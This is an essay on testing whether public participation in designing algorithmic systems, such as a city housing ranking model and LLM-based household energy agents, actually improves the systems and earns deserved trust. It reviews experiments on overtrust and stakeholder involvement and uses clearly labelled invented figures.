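Suppose the housing office has involved applicants at every stage, and a survey finds that they trust its ranking model more than they used to. The model may have improved, or the applicants may just have liked the people they worked with. Participation has made the system more trustworthy, and earned that trust, only if four things are true:

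1. Participants told the developers something true that the developers didn't already know.
2. This information changed a decision about the system.
3. The change improved a property that someone can measure, such as accuracy or fairness.
4. People's trust followed that property, so it would have fallen if the system had got worse.

If each of these four conditions held in 70% of projects, independently of the others, all four would hold in only 24%. Few projects check more than one or two. WeBuildAI, for example, did not test the third. Evaluators can use Magana Arango and Shilton's map of tasks to decide where to look, but they still have to run the tests.

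| What must be true | A test | A sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Participants' information was true and new | Developers list the faults they expect before the sessions, then check participants' claims against records | Every claim was wrong or already on the list |
| It changed a decision | Compare dated design plans from before and after the sessions | The plans are the same, or differ for other reasons |
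| The change improved the system | Run versions with and without the change on cases nobody has used | The changed version does no better |
| Trust follows quality | Show people a good version and a faulty one | They trust both equally |

### Logging what participants changed

The city can use old files to check whether applicants with poor English lose out because of incomplete forms, but not whether the developers already knew this. For that, it needs a dated list of the faults the developers expected, written before they hear from participants, because people who hear a good point easily believe they would have thought of it anyway. Such a list takes very little effort to write.

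Some contributions are value judgments, such as the view that a homeless family should come before a single person who has waited longer. The city cannot check these against its files, but it can put the same choice, with the same background information, to a larger random sample of applicants. If most of them reject the rule, the workshop was a poor guide to applicants' values.

A project could check whether input changed a decision by using the participation ledger Mushkani proposed in February 2026, which also includes the vouchers and credits described earlier. Every contribution, such as a workshop comment or a complaint, gets a permanent identifier. When developers change the data, the model or its rules, they record the change and cite the contributions behind it. They also attach a test that anyone with access can run on the versions before and after the change, and on later versions.

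In the housing example, the applicants' comment would lead to an entry for removing form completeness from the model. The test might use 50 pairs of applications that differ only in whether an irrelevant box is blank. If the model ranks the two applications in a pair differently after a later update, the fault has returned.

Mushkani examined whether the public documents of four participatory urban projects explained how participants' contributions had led to changes. Three projects explained this only in general terms, and the fourth didn't explain it at all. The projects may have kept better records than they published, but an outsider couldn't have checked their claims about participants' influence.

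The ledger would only partly solve this. It records what developers claim to have changed in response to a contribution, but not whether they would have made the change anyway. Developers who already planned to drop form completeness could credit the applicants to seem responsive. Plans dated before the sessions would reveal this. The ledger should also include rejected contributions, so that readers can see how often developers turned them down.

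Mushkani warns of "performative compliance", in which an organisation fills in the fields without giving up any power. One proposed check is whether an independent reviewer, given limited time, can trace a contribution to a change and verify the test. The paper doesn't report any use of the ledger in a running public service. A detailed record could also compromise privacy by identifying a tenant who criticised the city and later wants to withdraw.

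### Comparing versions with and without the input

A logged change may still be useless. To find out, the city can keep the original model, build a revised one, and run both on applications that neither the developers nor the participants have seen. These invented results are for 1,000 applications that independent reviewers judged urgent:

| | Original model | Revised model |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent cases found among 100 applicants who need an interpreter | 60 | 75 |
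| Urgent cases found among 900 other applicants | 720 | 711 |
| Total found | 780 | 786 |

The change narrows the gap between the groups from 20 percentage points to 4. Everyone else does slightly worse, and the total hardly changes.

The revised model has also had more of the developers' time. A fair test would compare it with a version that the developers spent the same extra weeks improving without participants. Collective Constitutional AI did not include such a comparison.

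Testing whether participants predicted harms correctly takes longer. Suppose they list ten specific harms before launch, and over the next year complaints and random checks reveal twelve kinds of harm, six of them on the list. If the developers' own list had four of those six, participation added only two correct predictions. Participants must also commit to a short list, because a long enough list would include almost any harm that occurred.

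If applicants warn that the model will miss families in temporary accommodation and the developers fix the problem, the harm will not occur, and the warning can look like a false alarm. To see whether the harm would have happened, the city can run the unfixed version on the same applications without acting on its results.

### Whether trust follows quality

Surveys usually ask whether participants trust the finished system, which can't show whether they would have trusted a bad one. A better test randomly assigns people to see results from either a good version or one with a known fault, without saying which. Here is how it might turn out, again with invented figures:

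| Share willing to rely on the model | Good version | Faulty version |
|---|---|---|
| People who took no part | 60% | 45% |
| Participants in project A | 85% | 80% |
| Participants in project B | 75% | 30% |

Project A produced the most trust, but its participants could barely tell a good model from a bad one. Project B taught people what to look for when judging a model.

People often misjudge whether a system works, even after using it. *Dice in the Black Box* (2018) describes a system that supposedly read people's moods from their writing but responded at random. Nearly twice as many users rated it accurate as inaccurate. They mostly looked for confirmation of what they had been told, although a short experiment should have been enough to show that the responses were random.

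In *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust* (2024), only 26% of people using an overconfident AI noticed the overconfidence. The rate of misuse, meaning reliance on the AI when it was wrong, was 41% with the overconfident AI and 28% with an AI whose stated confidence was accurate. Participation could help if it gave people practice at catching errors, but merely giving them more contact with a persuasive system could make the problem worse.

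### Twelve people and their energy agents

The most direct evidence that participation can produce undeserved trust comes from *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents* (Fell, 2026). Twelve people in the UK helped design AI agents to represent their own views on household energy. Such an agent might one day choose a tariff or decide when to charge a car.

Each participant first completed a survey about their values, personality, home and circumstances. GPT-5, running in Microsoft 365 Copilot, turned the answers into a written description of the person. In an online interview of about an hour, the participant corrected and added to the description. One participant wanted the agent to know about a health condition that could make turning down the heating dangerous.

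Participants then responded to three energy scenarios and saw their agents' responses. If the two differed substantially, the participant's comments were added to the description and the agent tried again. Later, participants and agents separately answered questions about five new scenarios. The participants never saw their agents' answers to these.

Ten of the twelve participants strongly agreed that their agent represented their preferences well, one somewhat agreed, and one strongly disagreed. But on the new scenarios, some agents always took the same side as their participant, while at least one almost never did.

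The errors also had a pattern:

- People sometimes chose "neither" when asked whether they supported or opposed a proposal, but agents never did. Agents also gave "strong" answers more often.
- On a proposal to slow car charging when renewable power was scarce, every case of opposite answers had the agent in favour and the person against. The people worried about needing the car urgently, while the agents' answers stressed benefits to the grid.
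- When a question asked for a number, people's answers varied widely and agents' answers clustered around the middle of the scale.
- Agents matched people best on questions where most people agreed anyway, so that knowing the individual mattered least.

A participant could hardly have noticed this, because it shows up only when someone compares many agents. If a government consulted a thousand agents about car charging, their errors wouldn't cancel out, so the result could overstate public support even if nearly every person represented was satisfied with their agent.

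Fell calls the process an "overtrust engine" and proposes several causes of the overtrust. The testing was limited, and participants could correct bad answers, so most finished the interview having seen good ones. Another possible cause is the Barnum effect, in which people tend to find general statements accurate if they believe the statements were written for them. Participants were pleased by matches and may have remembered them better than failures, perhaps because people value things they helped to make.

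The last cause is social desirability, the wish to look good to oneself or others. One participant liked a tariff rule because it would discourage people from watching television all day. The agent answered that some households would struggle to change their habits. Agreement increased because the participant then moved towards the agent's view, deciding that its answer had captured "everything that I would want".

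These results warrant caution. Twelve people are too few to show how common overtrust is, and Fell doesn't claim otherwise. All the agents used the same model. Few people have settled views on slowing car charging, so a mismatch may mean the person would have answered differently on another day.

The study also had no comparison group of people rating an agent they hadn't helped to design, so it can't show that co-design caused the high ratings. A larger study could give some people an agent built from the survey alone, and others a stranger's agent presented as their own. If people rated these agents as highly as co-designed ones, the Barnum effect would be a better explanation than participation.

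Asking people the same questions twice, two weeks apart, would help account for unsettled preferences by showing how often people repeat their own answers. An agent that matches their answers 70% of the time is doing well if they repeat only 75% of them, but poorly if they repeat 95%.

Participants supplied accurate, new information that changed the descriptions, but Fell doesn't compare the corrected agents with the original ones on the new scenarios, so it is unclear whether the corrections helped there. The participants trusted the agents anyway, though they wanted them to begin by giving advice and to act only with permission. Fell suggests presenting an agent as a well-informed adviser rather than a copy of the user, and restricting it to decisions where tests have shown that it matches them.

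### What taking part does to trust

Larger experiments suggest that taking part affects some kinds of trust more than others. Momme, Hendriks and Enzingmüller (2025), in *From Participation to Trust?*, gave 725 people different degrees of involvement in designing an article about science. Active participation made the scientist seem more benevolent and honest, but not more expert, and it didn't make the article more credible. This is sensible, because inviting people to help is some evidence of good intentions but very little evidence of competence. The experiment wasn't about AI, but if people respond to AI developers in the same way, "trust" is too broad for a survey question.

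Giving users control over a system doesn't necessarily raise their trust in it. In *Steering Recommendations and Visualising Its Impact* (2023), adolescents who could adjust the difficulty of recommended exercises didn't trust the learning platform significantly more than those who couldn't. But when they explained their trust, they mentioned twice as often whether the exercises suited their level, and some questioned whether the algorithm was as competent as a teacher. A project that measured only average trust would have recorded a failure and missed that these users had started to judge the platform on more relevant grounds.

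Fulay (2026), in *AI and Collective Decisions*, tested a system in which an AI interviewer collects people's experiences of a policy issue and a display shows those experiences beside predicted support for the policy. In a randomised experiment with 181 people, using the display increased trust and the perceived legitimacy of decisions, even though everyone saw decisions go against their preferences. The display could help people accept a fair decision that went against them, but it might equally help an organisation win acceptance for a bad one. Researchers should test it with both kinds of decision.

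### People who only hear about it

Kallina and colleagues analysed guidance from 29 organisations and found that 16 expected participation to increase public understanding and trust. But most people affected by a system will never attend a workshop, and the evidence is mixed on whether they trust the system more because others took part.

In *The importance of effectiveness versus transparency and stakeholder involvement*, König, Felfeli and colleagues (2022) asked more than 3,000 Germans to choose between imaginary algorithms for predicting burglaries or skin cancer. The algorithms varied in cost, transparency, the share of cases they caught, and whether stakeholders had been involved in the design. People were more likely to choose an algorithm if stakeholders had been involved, but they valued this less than transparency. They would also give up testing by independent experts for an algorithm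 that caught about 4 to 6 percentage points more cases.

This is understandable, since who attended the design meetings matters less to a patient who already knows how many cancers a model finds. But the choices didn't cover false alarms, which stakeholders might have raised.

More worryingly, people gave no more credit for asking stakeholders' consent than for asking their opinion. If that holds generally, an organisation can win as much public approval by consulting stakeholders as by giving them a veto, which makes participation-washing easy. People's approval was also a poor guide to quality, since those shown algorithms that caught only 5 to 15% of cases were no more inclined to reject them than those shown ones that caught 85 to 95%.

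*What Do People Want From Algorithms?* (Haim and Yogev, 2025) reports a similar experiment with 1,213 American adults. Explanations, notice, a chance to be heard and human involvement made government algorithms more acceptable. Haim and Yogev had expected stakeholder engagement to help too, but they don't list it among the key components of public support. People may care more about having a say in their own case than about whether others had a say in the design.

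Simply announcing good intentions seems to do little to build trust. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025) describes a Belgian experiment in which general information about ethical AI barely changed people's trust in government projects. Their existing attitudes to privacy, government and AI predicted their trust better than the information did.

Research on citizens' assemblies is more encouraging. Germann, Marien and Muradova (2022), in *Scaling Up?*, asked 1,309 Irish people to judge an imaginary decision about a basic income that always went against their wishes. People rated the decision as fairer when told that a randomly selected assembly had advised on it, by about 1 point on a 10-point scale if the decision followed the advice and about half a point if it didn't. They became more willing to accept the decision only if it followed the advice. The benefits came from people with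 little trust in politicians.

Who sits on the assembly also matters. *Mini-Publics, (Lack of) Representativeness, and Legitimacy Beliefs* (Germann, 2025) reports a second Irish experiment, with 1,308 people. An assembly that mirrored the population increased perceived fairness by about 60% of a standard deviation. Over-representing graduates, or people on the other side of the issue from the respondent, by 5 percentage points cut that gain roughly in half, and over-representing the other side by 20 points eliminated it.

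Everyone in the experiment learned the exact size of the bias, but the public rarely hears about such bias. A project with a skewed group of participants could therefore gain more trust by keeping quiet about who they were than by disclosing it.

The Irish effects may look larger than the German ones because the Irish participants had no performance figures and had to judge the decision by how it was made. Perhaps outsiders rely on participation when they have no better evidence of quality. That would be reasonable if participation reliably improved systems, but none of these experiments measured whether it did.

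### What participation can establish

Mehrotra and colleagues distinguish between the values that developers intend a system to serve, those its design embodies, and those it achieves in practice. Participants can say a great deal about the intended values and can sometimes inspect those in the design, but finding out which values the system achieves requires data from its use. The developers of Amsterdam's Smart Check aimed for fairness and built it into the design, but the pilot didn't achieve it.

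| Property | What participation can inform | What needs other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Validity | Whether the target and indicators mean what developers think they mean | Error rates on new cases from real use |
| Safety | Which failures would hurt people, and how | How often those failures happen, including in rare conditions |
| Fairness | Which groups to compare, and which errors matter most to them | Error rates for each group, with enough cases to tell a gap from chance |
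| Privacy | Which uses of their data people accept | Security tests, and attempts to identify people from the data |
| Transparency | Whether people can find and understand the explanations | Whether the explanations match how the system works |
| Accountability | Whether people know where to complain and what remedy they need | Records of replies and corrections, and legal powers to force them |

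Participants' judgment comes closest to being conclusive on transparency. If applicants can't understand a letter explaining a decision, the letter isn't clear, whatever the developers think. But a letter that everyone understands can still give the wrong reason for the decision.

### Trust as a moral relationship

Some philosophers would object to the whole table. *Beyond Abstract Compliance* (Amugongo, Asino and Bidwell, 2026) argues that people trust the institutions and professionals behind an AI system, and that meeting a list of standards doesn't make the system itself trustworthy. On this view, to trust someone is to accept being vulnerable to them while expecting honesty, respect and commitment in return, which software can't owe anyone.

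One account draws on Ubuntu, an African philosophy in which people become persons through their relationships with others. Its four principles are communitarianism, respect for others, integrity, and publicity about the design. Developers would work with a community over a long period instead of consulting it once. An organisation that ignored the people it served could fail by this standard even if it had passed every fairness test.

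A list of a system's properties can't explain why someone whom a housing office has wrongly accused of fraud may distrust its new model even after seeing excellent test results. Amugongo and colleagues hold that such distrust can be rational, and they seem right, because the results don't show how the office will treat that person when the model makes a mistake. A low score in a trust survey therefore doesn't always reflect a misunderstanding that the developers need to correct.

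But a good relationship can't replace the tests. Fell's participants enjoyed the interviews and had real control over their agents' descriptions, but they still couldn't see the pattern in the agents' errors. A developer also can't have a long relationship with each of 5,000 applicants, so most of them would have to rely on the relationship that a few representatives have with the city, and representatives can be won over by charm rather than evidence. Amugongo and colleagues illustrate their principles with cases from healthcare and education, so the claim that long-term collaboration produces deserved trust still needs testing.

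Some of what Amugongo and colleagues care about can be checked. The city can publish how many of its promised replies it sent on time, whether it told participants about bad test results, and whether it paused the model when it had said it would. An applicant deciding whether to trust the housing office would want to know whether it keeps its promises, though Amugongo and colleagues might object that this turns a relationship back into a checklist. The applicant could reasonably prefer a mediocre model run by an office that corrects its mistakes to a better one run by an office that never answers letters.
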